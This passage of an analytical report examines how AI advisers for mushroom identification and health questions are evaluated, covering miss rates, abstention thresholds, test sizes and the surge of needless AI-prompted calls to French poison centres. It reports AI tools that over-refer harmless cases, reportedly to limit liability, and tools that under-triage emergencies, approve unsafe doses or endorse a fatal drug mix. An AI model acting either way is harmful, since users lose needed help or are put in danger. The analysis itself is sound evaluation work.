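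About three-quarters of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Precision, the share of recommendations that are right, is therefore a poor measure of safety, because a model can score well by making only the few recommendations most likely to be right. In the study, safety was highest at a moderate level of restraint. Mushroom advice differs because a forager who gets no verdict can choose not to eat the mushroom. Once someone has eaten it, though, failing to tell them to go to hospital is a dangerous omission, much like those in the medical cases.

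The 2026 version of the study combines its ratings by counting a moderate harm as 8 mild ones and a severe harm as 24. Wu and colleagues chose those weights because small changes to them left the ranking of models stable. That is a sensible way to get a dependable ranking, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. If the severe harm is death, the ratio looks even less adequate than FungiCLEF's.

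*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) shows how a tool can do worst in emergencies, where errors matter most. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on how urgently people should seek care. They wrote 60 case descriptions and varied each in 16 ways, which gave 960 answers. Three physicians had independently assigned each case to one of four levels, from non-urgent to emergency, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

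The tool was more accurate at the middle levels of urgency than at the extremes. It was right for 35% of non-urgent cases and 48% of emergencies. In the other 52% of emergencies, it recommended care that was not urgent enough. It recommended that some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, seek care within 24 to 48 hours.

*ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (epocrates, 2026) adds that the tool correctly identified classic emergencies such as stroke. A test of textbook cases could therefore have missed the under-triage, just as a test of well-photographed adult death caps could miss errors in identifying mushrooms. Descriptions that minimised the symptoms also shifted the advice towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. That odds ratio would raise a 10% chance of less urgent advice to 57%.

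The tool's failure on emergencies would barely affect its overall accuracy. If 2% of real questions were emergencies, raising its success rate on them from 48% to 100% would add about one percentage point to its average, and getting slightly better at recognising colds could add more.

OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that it continually updates the model. The first objection has some merit because a real user can answer follow-up questions, but the trial by Bean and colleagues suggests that real conversations can also lose information. The 960 answers came from only 60 cases, so a few difficult ones could account for much of the 52%. Still, the failures are too frequent to attribute to chance wording.

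### When average accuracy is good enough

Accuracy has the advantage of being easy to measure. An evaluator needs only photographs with the right names, whereas the first version of NOHARM needed 12,747 ratings from physicians. Using AI to produce such ratings is not yet an easy alternative. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which describes an automated system for scoring harm in medical answers, cites a study in which different AI judges had almost no agreement on absolute scores.

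Accuracy is also more stable than the miss rate. In a test of 1,000 photographs, 10 of them of deadly specimens, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, while each additional deadly specimen the tool misses raises the miss rate by 10 points. A developer who compares two versions of an app by miss rate on such a test could easily keep the worse one by chance.

Finally, more accurate models often have lower miss rates, because a model that is better at telling mushrooms apart is usually better at identifying the deadly ones. In the 2023 contest, the most accurate team had the lowest poison cost and the least accurate had the highest. Macro F1 ranked all four teams in the same order as poison cost. The moderate correlations in NOHARM also support this defence of accuracy.

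Higher average accuracy means fewer dangerous errors if the model improves about equally on every species and the rule for turning a species name into a verdict on edibility stays the same. If a new version halves the errors on each species, it also halves how often it calls death caps edible. So accuracy is a reasonable guide for a developer choosing between early versions of one model trained on the same kind of data, particularly if the gap in accuracy is large.

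Average accuracy is a bad guide when an improvement comes from common harmless species, or when two tools differ in how cautious they are. IES's rule against risky edible names and Quesma's follow-up test are both examples. In Quesma's test, GPT-6 Astra named fewer mushrooms correctly but asked for more evidence when it was wrong. A developer who judged the change by accuracy alone would have reversed it.

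## When an adviser should decline, and what false alarms cost

GPT-6 Astra's extra caution in Quesma's test was probably worth the identifications it missed. But an adviser that declines too often wastes good meals, can flood medical services with needless calls, and may lose its users to a worse source.

### The decision threshold

Suppose p is the chance that a mushroom is deadly. Someone who eats it gets a meal with probability 1 − p and suffers the loss with probability p. An edible verdict is worth giving only if

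p × loss < (1 − p) × value of the meal

Since p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, and the condition becomes

p < value of the meal ÷ loss

Suppose a meal is worth $20, the case fatality is 10% and a life is valued at $10 million, which is close to the figure US agencies use when they weigh safety rules. The loss is then 10% of $10 million, or $1 million, and the limit is $20 ÷ $1 million, or 1 in 50,000. Someone who ate a mushroom exactly at the limit would have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying.

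The limit stays the same if only some users follow the advice, because those who ignore it neither get the meal nor run the risk. Counting hospital bills and liver transplants, which the $1 million leaves out, would make the limit stricter. If a $20 meal contains 20 different mushrooms and any one of them could poison it, the limit for each is 1 in a million. For someone with nothing else to eat, the meal might be worth $200, which would loosen the limit to 1 in 5,000.

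Whether an adviser can meet the limit depends on the base rate, the share of picked mushrooms that are deadly. Suppose the adviser calls 90% of harmless mushrooms edible and has a miss rate of 2%, meaning it also calls 2% of deadly ones edible. If one picked mushroom in 2,000 is deadly, about one in 90,000 of those it calls edible is deadly, which is within the limit. In a bloom where one in 50 is deadly, about one in 2,200 of those it calls edible is deadly, and the adviser would need a miss rate below about one in 1,100 to meet the limit.

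### Why a confidence score is not enough

A photo app's softmax formula gives each species a share, but it doesn't ensure that these shares match how often mushrooms are actually that species. If a developer allows an edible verdict whenever the deadly species' shares add up to less than 1 in 50,000, more than 1 in 50,000 of the approved mushrooms could still be deadly. The formula easily produces shares this small, because a raw score about 10.8 lower than another species' makes the share about 50,000 times smaller (e^10.8 ≈ 50,000).

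A score with that property is calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the cases it rates at 1% turn out to be true. The Belgian tool's certainty scores were poorly calibrated for toxic mushrooms. Developers can correct scores by comparing them with results on known mushrooms, but this is hard at the limit, because a developer would expect to find only one deadly mushroom among 50,000 photographs correctly rated at that level.

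Some of the risk also comes from mushrooms the forager doesn't photograph. If one basket in 10,000 contains an unphotographed death cap, users would face five times the acceptable risk even if the app never misjudged a picture.

Having a chatbot look for more evidence before answering doesn't reliably help. In *NoteVQA*, Jiang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested nine AI models on 252 photo questions that users of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese image-sharing platform, had put to other people. The best model got 52.8% right. Scores ranged from 25% to 44% on the 36 questions that asked what something was, and from 25% to 54% on the 24 that asked whether something, mostly food, had spoiled. These questions may be harder than the ones people usually ask chatbots, and they covered subjects from pets to jewellery rather than focusing on mushrooms.

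With web search, one of the models corrected 33 of its wrong answers but made 28 new errors. An AI judge attributed 111 of the model's 157 errors with search to settling on a wrong idea early and then looking for support.

### Chow's rule and the coverage curve

In 1970, the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that classifies patterns, such as printed characters, should refuse to answer. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and a fraction of that, t, to a refusal, so the machine should refuse whenever the chance that its best answer is wrong exceeds t. Chow proved that no other rule gives fewer errors for the same number of refusals, provided the machine has the true probabilities.

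If a refusal costs $20 and an error costs $1 million, t is again 1 in 50,000. But this simple version treats all errors alike, and some mushroom errors are far more dangerous than others. An app that assigns 50% to each of two edible boletes has a 50% chance of giving the wrong name but may have almost no chance of killing anyone. An app that assigns 99.9% to a parasol and 0.1% to the death cap is at 50 times the limit. Abstention should therefore depend on the total probability of deadly species, not on doubt about the name.

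A coverage curve shows how an adviser's error rate changes as it declines more cases. The evaluator ranks the test cases from safest to most dangerous by the adviser's own scores, lets the adviser answer a growing share of them, starting with the safest, and plots the error rate among its answers against that share, called its coverage. In an invented example, foragers submit a million mushrooms, 500 of them deadly, and the adviser either calls each one edible or declines to answer.

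| Coverage | Deadly mushrooms called edible | Risk across all edible verdicts | Risk among verdicts added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 1 in 300,000 | |
| 80% | 10 | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 90% | 60 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100% | 500 | 1 in 2,000 | About 1 in 230 |

The risk limit of 1 in 50,000 applies to each verdict, because a low average can hide a group of users who run twice the acceptable risk. Raising coverage from 60% to 80% adds 200,000 meals, worth $4 million, and eight deadly mushrooms, with an expected loss of $8 million. The adviser should therefore stop before 80%, even though the average risk there is well below the limit and might satisfy a developer.

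### The French poison centre overload

The calculation so far counts only one lost meal as the harm of a refusal. This understates the harm if the adviser also sends the user to someone whose time is scarce. On 23 July 2026 Google launched AI Overviews, AI-written summaries shown with its search results, in France. Jérôme Langrand, head of the Paris poison centre, told the news agency AFP that calls rose sharply from that day (*Manger du moisi, c'est grave?*, published by the Canadian site Noovo Info, 2026). People rang about a yoghurt one day past its date, or a salad that had had a slug in it. Some apologised, saying the matter seemed trivial but the AI had frightened them and given them the number.

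The figures vary in quality:

| City | Rise in calls, July–August | Other figures from the centres |
|---|---|---|
| Marseille | 78% | Up 140% "recently"; about 200 calls a day, double the earlier number |
| Bordeaux | 51% | 42% to 51% |
| Lyon | 33% | None |
| Toulouse | 22% | 250 to 300 calls a day, against about 100 normally |
| Paris | None | Up by more than 100% at times |

The July–August figures look like actual counts, although AFP does not give the comparison period. The figures on the right are less precise. Marseille's daily total comes from *ChatGPT напугал, Google перестраховался, врачи не справляются. ИИ перегрузил токсикологические центры Франции* (Antipov, 2026), and the Toulouse total from *Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois ?* (Korvaul, 2026). Both articles draw partly on AFP's reporting, so their agreement with it on other points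 is not independent confirmation.

The two-month figures probably understate the increase because they include 22 days before the launch. If calls were normal on those days, Marseille's 78% implies a rise of about 121% afterwards, not far from the 140% that its head, Katharina von Fabeck, gave later. The same correction raises Toulouse's figure only from 22% to 34%, so either calls there kept rising in the autumn or the two figures measure different things.

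Langrand also estimates that in at least half of calls, people say they have consulted Google, ChatGPT or something similar. This is a staff estimate, and it doesn't mean that AI caused half the calls. Some of these people would have phoned anyway, and others would once have found the number through an ordinary search. But if calls doubled and half the callers had consulted an AI first, that would be consistent with AI having caused the rise. Mushrooms can't explain much of it, because the 700 or so poisonings that French centres recorded from September to mid-October come to about two a day for each of the eight centres.

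Calls to Belgium's poison centre rose by only 1.33% in 2025, according to Centre Antipoisons' *Rapport Annuel 2025* (2026). Staff there had noticed calls prompted by AI. Some of these were very appropriate referrals, some involved no risk, and some came from people who wanted an expert to confirm what an AI had told them. In Switzerland, calls to Tox Info Suisse were already growing faster than the population in 2024, so part of the pressure on such services predates the French surge.

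The Belgian centre hopes a new website will answer simple questions and keep the line free. It partly credits the site for a fall in information requests in 2025, but the site opened on 1 December, too late to have had much effect that year. French doctors say it is too early to know whether the Belgian approach works.

### What a needless call costs

Most of the French callers were in no danger, but they compete for the same help with people who are. Marseille has one telephone line, which emergency doctors also use when a patient in a coma needs an antidote. Von Fabeck describes 40 calls an hour between 18:30 and 22:00, and one staff member on duty overnight. In Paris, two doctors have already stopped doing this work.

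Waiting times can grow much faster than the number of calls. Suppose one person answers calls that arrive at random and last five minutes on average, with the usual mix of short and long ones. The standard formula for such a queue is

average wait = average call length × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of time the person is busy. At four calls an hour u is one third, and callers wait 2.5 minutes on average. At eight calls an hour u is two thirds, and they wait 10 minutes. Twice as many calls have made the wait four times as long, and the doctor with the comatose patient waits too unless someone can put that call first.

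On 14 October the association of French poison centres asked the health ministry for €2 million a year to cope with the surge. The ministry says it is studying solutions. At roughly the value of life used above, the funding would be worth its cost if it prevented one death every five years.

Doctors have also asked Google, Mistral AI and the makers of ChatGPT and Claude to improve their tools' answers, but none had replied by 26 November. The centres are considering a recorded message asking people without symptoms to call back during working hours. That could reduce the load, but it would be dangerous for anyone who had eaten a death cap a few hours earlier and still felt well. Antipov reports that doctors are reluctant to discourage calls because they might miss a real poisoning.

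Korvaul blames developers' wish to avoid legal liability. None of the companies has confirmed this, but a company could face a lawsuit if its chatbot reassured someone who then died, while a needless call to a poison centre costs it nothing. A developer that counted only its own costs would therefore tell almost everyone to call.

### "May I eat this?" and "I ate this"

An adviser that refuses to answer "May I eat this?" protects the person asking, who can still safely leave the mushroom alone. The same refusal may delay treatment for someone who has already eaten it.

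| | "May I eat this?" | "I ate this" |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous error | An edible verdict on a deadly mushroom | Telling a poisoned person to wait at home |
| False alarm | A wasted meal | A needless call or hospital visit |
| Effect of a bare refusal | Safe if the user obeys | Lost time |
| Facts the adviser needs | What the mushroom looks like and where it grew | Also who ate it, how much and when |

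The second question has its own threshold. Suppose a needless call costs $50 in staff time and worry, and prompt treatment lowers the chance of dying from a deadly mushroom from 20% to 10%. An early call is then worth $1 million to someone who has eaten one, so the adviser should recommend calling whenever the chance that the user has done so exceeds $50 ÷ $1 million, or 1 in 20,000. If overloaded lines raised the cost of a needless call to $200, the threshold would be 1 in 5,000. At a base rate of 1 in 2,000, an unidentified wild mushroom justifies a call at either cost, while a yoghurt one day past its date almost certainly doesn't.

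A parent whose toddler has bitten a mushroom on the lawn needs to be told at once to phone a poison centre, keep what is left of the mushroom and not wait for symptoms. A chatbot can give that advice without identifying the mushroom. Most such children will be fine, and the centre can often say so. Centre Antipoisons considers reassurance part of its job, because it keeps people from crowding doctors' surgeries and emergency departments unnecessarily.

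Some toxicologists think chatbots shouldn't answer the second question at all. Craig Smollin, a medical director in California's poison control system, argues in Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns* that AI assistants "can't safely evaluate an exposure", because the risk depends on age, weight, dose, timing and the exact product. A chatbot could ask about all of these. A stronger argument for phoning poison control is that a nurse can notice when an answer doesn't make sense and can call back the next day, when someone who ate a death cap may be in the false recovery.

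### What people do after a refusal

A refusal prevents a poisoning only if the user then leaves the mushroom alone. Suppose 1,000 users each show an adviser a deadly mushroom. If the adviser always answers and has a miss rate of 2%, it wrongly reassures 20 of them. If 60% of those 20 eat the mushroom and everyone else heeds the warning, 12 people are poisoned. Declining every time does better only if fewer than 12 of the 1,000 users, or 1.2%, eat the mushroom anyway.

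Nobody knows that share, but it could easily be higher than 1.2%, since many of the French patients in 2022 had eaten mushrooms that no one had tried to identify. Some people who get a refusal will ask a neighbour or try another app that will give them an answer. Others would eat the mushroom only after a definite yes, so a refusal protects them completely.

Users can also keep asking. Smollin warns that chatbots can start with good advice and drift into unsafe answers when someone repeats a question. If a chatbot answered "edible" one time in 20, and each attempt were independent, someone who asked five times would have a 23% chance of getting that answer at least once. Patients can also draw out unsafe answers without meaning to. ICT&health's *AI-chatbots onderschatten risico slaapapneu* warns that chatbots may wrongly reassure people with possible sleep apnoea who play down their symptoms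 or resist seeing a specialist.

Obliging answers can be dangerous for questions about drugs as well as mushrooms. Drummond's *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control* describes a 19-year-old in California who died after combining kratom, a herbal drug, with the sedative Xanax. ChatGPT had told him the combination would smooth out his high. It should have declined to recommend the mixture, but a bare refusal might have sent him to an online forum, so it also needed to explain that the combination could stop his breathing.

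If an adviser warns about every mushroom, its warnings carry no information, because the chance that a mushroom is deadly stays at the base rate, say 1 in 2,000. If it warns about 99% of deadly mushrooms and 20% of harmless ones, the chance after a warning is about 1 in 400. Even if it warns about just 2% of harmless ones, the chance is only about 1 in 41. Someone who ignored such a warning would usually come to no harm and might trust the next one less. A good warning therefore needs to include a reason the user can check, such as a cup at the base of the stem.

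### How current chatbots hedge

Quesma's follow-up test is the best guide to how 2026 models handle a forager's question. The models added a caution to nearly every wrong name, but every mushroom in the test was poisonous, so the result can't show whether they warn less about edible ones. If they add the same caution to a photograph of a cep, which is edible, the caution doesn't help a forager tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones.

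The test also didn't measure what people would do with the answers. An answer can include a caveat and still tell the user that the mushroom is edible, as in "This looks like a parasol, which is edible when cooked, but always check with an expert." An evaluator who searched for the word "expert" would score that answer as cautious. A clear warning would be "Do not eat this. From above, a young death cap can look the same." Even clear warnings can fail, as they apparently did with the Doubao user.

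In a hypothetical example, users submit 1,000 deadly mushrooms, and a chatbot gives 170 of them the name of an edible species, always with a warning. Quesma's models misnamed death caps at that rate in the first test. If 5% of people who see a familiar edible species named eat the mushroom despite the warning, and 1% of the others do, about 17 people are poisoned. If the chatbot gave the same warning without any name, and 1% of all users ate the mushroom, 10 would be poisoned.

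An experiment could replace those guesses. Researchers could show people the same photograph with differently worded answers and ask whether they would cook the mushroom. The experiment would be safe as a game, like the Austrian mushroom hunts, though people may take more risks in a game than they would with mushrooms they were actually going to eat.

### A flat ban or graded answers

France's food safety agency and Magali Labadie of Bordeaux's poison centre both advise foragers not to rely on identification apps. Their advice comes closest to an outright ban on apps telling anyone that a wild mushroom is safe to eat, but a ban would put the duty on developers rather than foragers.

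The arithmetic strongly favors such a ban. The user loses a $20 meal, and no developer can yet show from a photograph that the risk is below 1 in 50,000. Even the cautious tool in the earlier comparison would exceed that limit. If it called 60,000 mushrooms edible, five of them would be deadly, or one in 12,000. A ban is also easy to audit because any edible verdict breaks it, so the evaluator doesn't need a mycologist to identify the mushroom.

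The alternative is a graded answer, which varies with the danger and the evidence. FungiCLEF's scoring would have penalised a tool that called everything poisonous, and the Australian researchers who tested three apps thought such tools might become useful to the public. App makers have a commercial reason to favour graded answers, since an app that declines to answer is hard to sell. Supporters can also argue that some people will eat the mushroom whatever the adviser does, and would be safer with a good answer than with none.

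A ban is also hard to word well. An app barred only from using the word "edible" can still display "parasol mushroom" and leave the user to look up whether it is safe to eat. A ban that also covers the names of edible species takes a useful tool away from naturalists who don't intend to eat what they find.

Users can also come to treat an adviser's refusal to comment as advice. Suppose an adviser identifies and warns about 90% of deadly mushrooms and declines to comment on all other mushrooms. If 1 in 2,000 mushrooms is deadly, one that gets no comment has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being deadly. Regular users might learn that no comment usually means a mushroom is safe to eat, although the risk is still two and a half times the limit.

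The case for banning chatbots from calling a wild mushroom edible based on a photograph still seems stronger, as long as they can give every other kind of help. A chatbot could name the genus, describe the deadly lookalikes, explain how to dig up the base of the stem and give the address of the nearest inspection point. The main uncertainty is how many people would eat the mushroom anyway, and a trial could measure that before any regulator made the ban permanent.

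By the same reasoning, the ban should not extend to ordinary food. French toxicologists want AI tools to stop sending people to them over harmless meals, which requires the tools to tell people when something is safe. It is consistent for a chatbot to reassure someone about yesterday's yoghurt but refuse to approve a white mushroom from the woods, because the chance of death is far below the limit for the yoghurt and unknown for the mushroom.

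## How large a test must be to show that deadly errors are rare

A developer seeking an exemption from such a ban would have to show that fewer than 1 in 50,000 of its app's "edible" verdicts are for deadly mushrooms. The obvious test is to show the app deadly specimens and count how many it calls edible. If the count is zero, the app may be safe, or the test may have been too small to reveal its errors.

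### What a test with no errors shows

Suppose an app has a miss rate of p, and an evaluator shows it n deadly specimens that are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through the test without a miss is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, the evaluator can rule out any miss rate that would have made such a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest miss rate that remains possible is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

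upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When n is large, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Deadly specimens tested, with no misses | Highest miss rate the result allows |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The Australian test of three apps probably included five death caps. Even an app that had recognised all five could have had a miss rate of 45%.

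The 95% means that an app exactly at the limit would pass only one time in 20. If evaluators gave ten deadly specimens each to 20 apps that all had a miss rate of 26%, about one app would get a perfect score. The 95% is not the chance that the app is below the limit.

If the app misses one specimen, the evaluator needs about 47,000 specimens instead of 30,000 to show that its miss rate is below 1 in 10,000. Good apps will often fail the 30,000-specimen test, which allows no misses. An app with a true miss rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. For a 95% chance, its miss rate would have to be about 1 in 600,000.

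### Reaching the limit of 1 in 50,000

The limit applies to "edible" verdicts, so the most direct test is to have mycologists identify the mushrooms in a random sample of those verdicts. By the same formula, the evaluator needs about 150,000 "edible" verdicts with no deadly mushroom among them. At five minutes each, the identifications would take 12,500 hours, or about seven years for one full-time mycologist.

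Testing only deadly specimens is much cheaper. The evaluator can convert the miss rate into the risk of an edible verdict:

share of edible verdicts that are on deadly mushrooms = base rate × miss rate ÷ share of all verdicts that are "edible"

If 1% of specimens are deadly and 60% of all verdicts are "edible", keeping deadly errors below one in 50,000 "edible" verdicts requires a miss rate below 0.12% (0.60 ÷ 0.01 ÷ 50,000). Testing about 2,500 deadly specimens without a miss would show that, and this is a sixtieth of the number of "edible" verdicts needed to show it directly.

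This saving depends on knowing the base rate. In the next table, the share of "edible" verdicts stays at 60% and only the share of mushrooms that are deadly changes.

| Share of specimens that are deadly | Miss rate must be below | Deadly specimens needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | 2.4% | About 125 |
| 1% | 0.12% | About 2,500 |
| 2% | 0.06% | About 5,000 |
| 5% | 0.024% | About 12,500 |

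A developer who assumed the lowest base rate could claim success after testing 125 specimens, but an app with a 2.4% miss rate would be at 40 times the limit in a bloom where 2% of mushrooms are deadly. Poison centre records can't show which row applies, so a careful evaluator would use the highest base rate that users are likely to meet. Directly sampling the app's "edible" verdicts avoids this problem, but the result holds only for the places and weeks sampled.

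Even 2,500 deadly specimens would be hard to find. No species in the Danish Fungi 2020 dataset has that many photographs. In Quesma's follow-up test of 360 photographs, eight of the nine models never gave a poisonous mushroom an edible name without a warning. If those photographs were independent, each of the eight could still make that error up to 0.8% of the time, nearly seven times the 0.12% limit. The photographs showed only 19 species, though, so they were probably not independent.

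### Fifty photographs of the same death cap

An evaluator who is short of specimens might photograph each one many times. But if a death cap is young and slug-eaten, it will look that way in every photograph, and an app that gets one photograph wrong will probably get others wrong too. Correlation measures how strongly these errors go together: 0 means that an error on one photograph makes an error on the next no more likely, and 1 means that the app gets all the photographs of a specimen right or all of them wrong. With a miss rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.5, an app that has missed a specimen in one photograph has about a 50% chance of missing it in the next.

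If each specimen has m photographs, a standard formula gives the number of independent photographs that the test is worth:

effective number = total photographs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × correlation)

With 100 specimens, 50 photographs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the test's 5,000 photographs provide only as much information as 5,000 ÷ 25.5, or about 196, independent photographs. If the app makes no errors, an evaluator who ignores the correlation will report a miss rate below 0.06%, but the limit based on 196 photographs is about 1.5%, or 25 times as high. More photographs of the same specimens would hardly help, because 100 specimens with this correlation can never provide more information than 200 independent photographs. The formula describes how precisely a test estimates a rate, so it is only a rough guide when there are no errors.

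Errors can also cluster by species, place or photographer. A perfect score on 2,500 death caps from one Californian park would be weak evidence of accuracy on destroying angels, or even on death caps in a French oak wood.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they ask a model the same question several times. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI models on 230 questions about taking acetaminophen (paracetamol) or ibuprofen, and collected five answers per question from each model. To calculate margins of error, they repeatedly drew random samples of questions, keeping each question's five answers together. An evaluator of mushroom apps could sample specimens in the same way, keeping each specimen's photographs together. But the method fails when a test has no misses, because every sample drawn from it will also have none. In that case, the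 safest course is to count specimens and ignore the extra photographs.

### Asking again until the answer is yes

Evaluators usually score one answer per photograph, which understates the risk to a forager who keeps asking until the answer is "edible". If an app has a 1% chance of calling a deadly specimen edible on each independent try, the chance that it does so at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%.

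The tries may not be independent, and the same average can hide very different risks. Here are three invented apps, each with a 1% miss rate on a single try:

| How the errors fall | Miss rate on one try | Miss rate if the user stops at the first "edible" in five tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every deadly mushroom has a 1% chance of an edible verdict | 1% | 4.9% |
| 2% of deadly mushrooms have a 50% chance, the rest none | 1% | 1.9% |
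| 1% of deadly mushrooms always get an edible verdict, the rest never do | 1% | 1% |

Repeating the question doesn't help with the third app either. A cautious user who asks five times to check for disagreement will get the same answer each time. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) proposes separating such cases by giving a model at least five wordings of each question. It classes the question as reliable if the model answers every wording correctly, brittle if it answers only some correctly, and absent if it answers none correctly. An evaluator could report deadly specimens in the same three groups.

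The dosing test shows that models can repeat their errors. GPT-5.6-terra gave its most common answer to a question 93.6% of the time, the highest rate of any model, but that answer was right for only 54.8% of the questions. Kousar and colleagues also found that the eight models each approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the 114 doses that broke the rules on the label. In one case, GPT-4o-mini approved 2,000 milligrams of paracetamol twice a day because it checked the daily total but not the limit of 1,000 milligrams for a single dose.

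Those rates probably understate the danger to someone who keeps asking. The researchers counted an approval only if it was the most common of the five answers. If three answers were no and two were yes, they scored the model as refusing, even though a patient who stopped at the first yes would have taken the dose.

People also reword their questions. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes a model's stability when the same prompt is repeated from its stability when irrelevant details change. The second can be much worse. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, two identical runs of one model agreed on 97.2% of answers. On 15 reworded questions, consistency across ten models ranged from 67% to 93%. Most models kept a correct answer when a user challenged it in one line, but one abandoned it 20% of the time. The rewording test was small, and both the rewording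 and challenge results came from scripts outside the main test. Still, an evaluator who only repeats the same prompt will probably overestimate how stable an app is.

An AI system can give different results for identical inputs. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that reviewed each patient's medicines ten times from the same records. Its results were highly consistent for only 27 of 190 patients.

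### Worst-of-k scores

Some medical AI tests now report a worst-of-k score. The evaluator collects k answers to each question, keeps the lowest score, and averages these scores over all the questions. If answers can only be right or wrong, the result is the share of questions on which all k answers are right.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) contains 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that average scores doubled within a year, but worst-case performance was a third lower than the average, and models remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing context.

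*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applied the same measure to 60 clinical cases, with ten answers to each. When only the worst of the ten answers counted, the score of MedGPT, a specialised medical model, fell by about a third. The scores of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B fell by two-thirds, and Claude 3.7's fell below 0.1. These models are now old and 60 cases is a small sample, so the size of the drop matters more here than the ranking.

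OpenAI's successor test, HealthBench Professional, has 525 tasks from physicians' conversations, and its main score is an average over those tasks. *MDIA* (2026) lists 0.590 for ChatGPT for Clinicians as the best published result. A hospital can't tell from that average how bad the worst of ten answers would be.

A worst-of-k score isn't a miss rate, because it doesn't separate health advice that could kill from an answer that loses points for omitting a useful follow-up question. It also covers only the questions in the test. *CARM* (2026), which uses the measure on mathematics problems, warns against reading it as robustness to a different mix of questions or to deliberate attacks. For mushrooms, the closest equivalent would be the share of deadly specimens that are called edible at least once in k tries.

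### Humanity's First Exam

Identifying a mushroom from a picture depends on noticing small details, such as a faint ring on the stem, and AI models that do advanced mathematics can still fail at this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions.

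On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and the related versions, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. On average, each of the five failed at least once in about 19 of the 136 families. For the weakest of the 18 models, the share of families it solved at least sometimes was 80 percentage points higher than the share it solved consistently.

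Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning time helped far less with pictures than with text, presumably because a model that has misread the picture then reasons from the wrong facts. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 questions on visual tasks such as counting and tracking, also found that models were consistently weak at things ordinary people do easily.

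These results weaken the argument that a model must be reliable at spotting a cup at the base of a mushroom's stem because it can solve much harder problems. But the exam didn't test mushroom identification, and the results don't give an error rate for everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so models would make more errors on the exam than on a random sample of easy questions.

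### The same problem in aircraft and cars

Aircraft software poses the same difficulty. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. This amounts to about one failure every 10 billion hours. Testing a single copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

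Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a long run without failure should lead people to expect. For someone with no earlier evidence, the chance of a further period t without failure, after a period t₀ without one, is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

So after 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of one within the next 1,000. By the same reasoning, if an app has called none of 2,500 deadly mushrooms edible, there is an even chance that it will call at least one of the next 2,500 edible.

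Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. Showing a 20% improvement would take about 11 billion miles. The paper concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

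Mushroom apps are easier to test in one respect, because foragers ask few questions and an app can answer each in seconds. Butler and Finelli noted that testing becomes feasible for systems that get inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that gets one input a month needs only 16 days of testing to reach a standard that would take over a million years for one that gets ten inputs a second. A developer could run 150,000 photographs through a mushroom app in a day or two, though most of the expense would be in finding the mushrooms and establishing what they are.

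Showing a miss rate of 0.12% is therefore demanding but feasible, while stricter goals soon become infeasible to test. Suppose users receive 10 million edible verdicts a year, eat half of the mushrooms, and die in a tenth of the cases where they eat a deadly one. An app at the limit of 1 in 50,000 would cause ten deaths a year. To bring that below one, the developer would have to show a risk of less than 1 in 500,000, which takes 1.5 million edible verdicts, or 25,000 deadly specimens at a base rate of 1%.

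One way around the problem is to demand less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that set one failure in 10,000 demands as the best reliability anyone could assume for safety-critical software, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. For foragers, that would be an inspector who checks what they picked before anyone cooks it. Other engineers think pessimism about measuring reliability can go too far. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that such measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all of them.

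### Evidence from before the test

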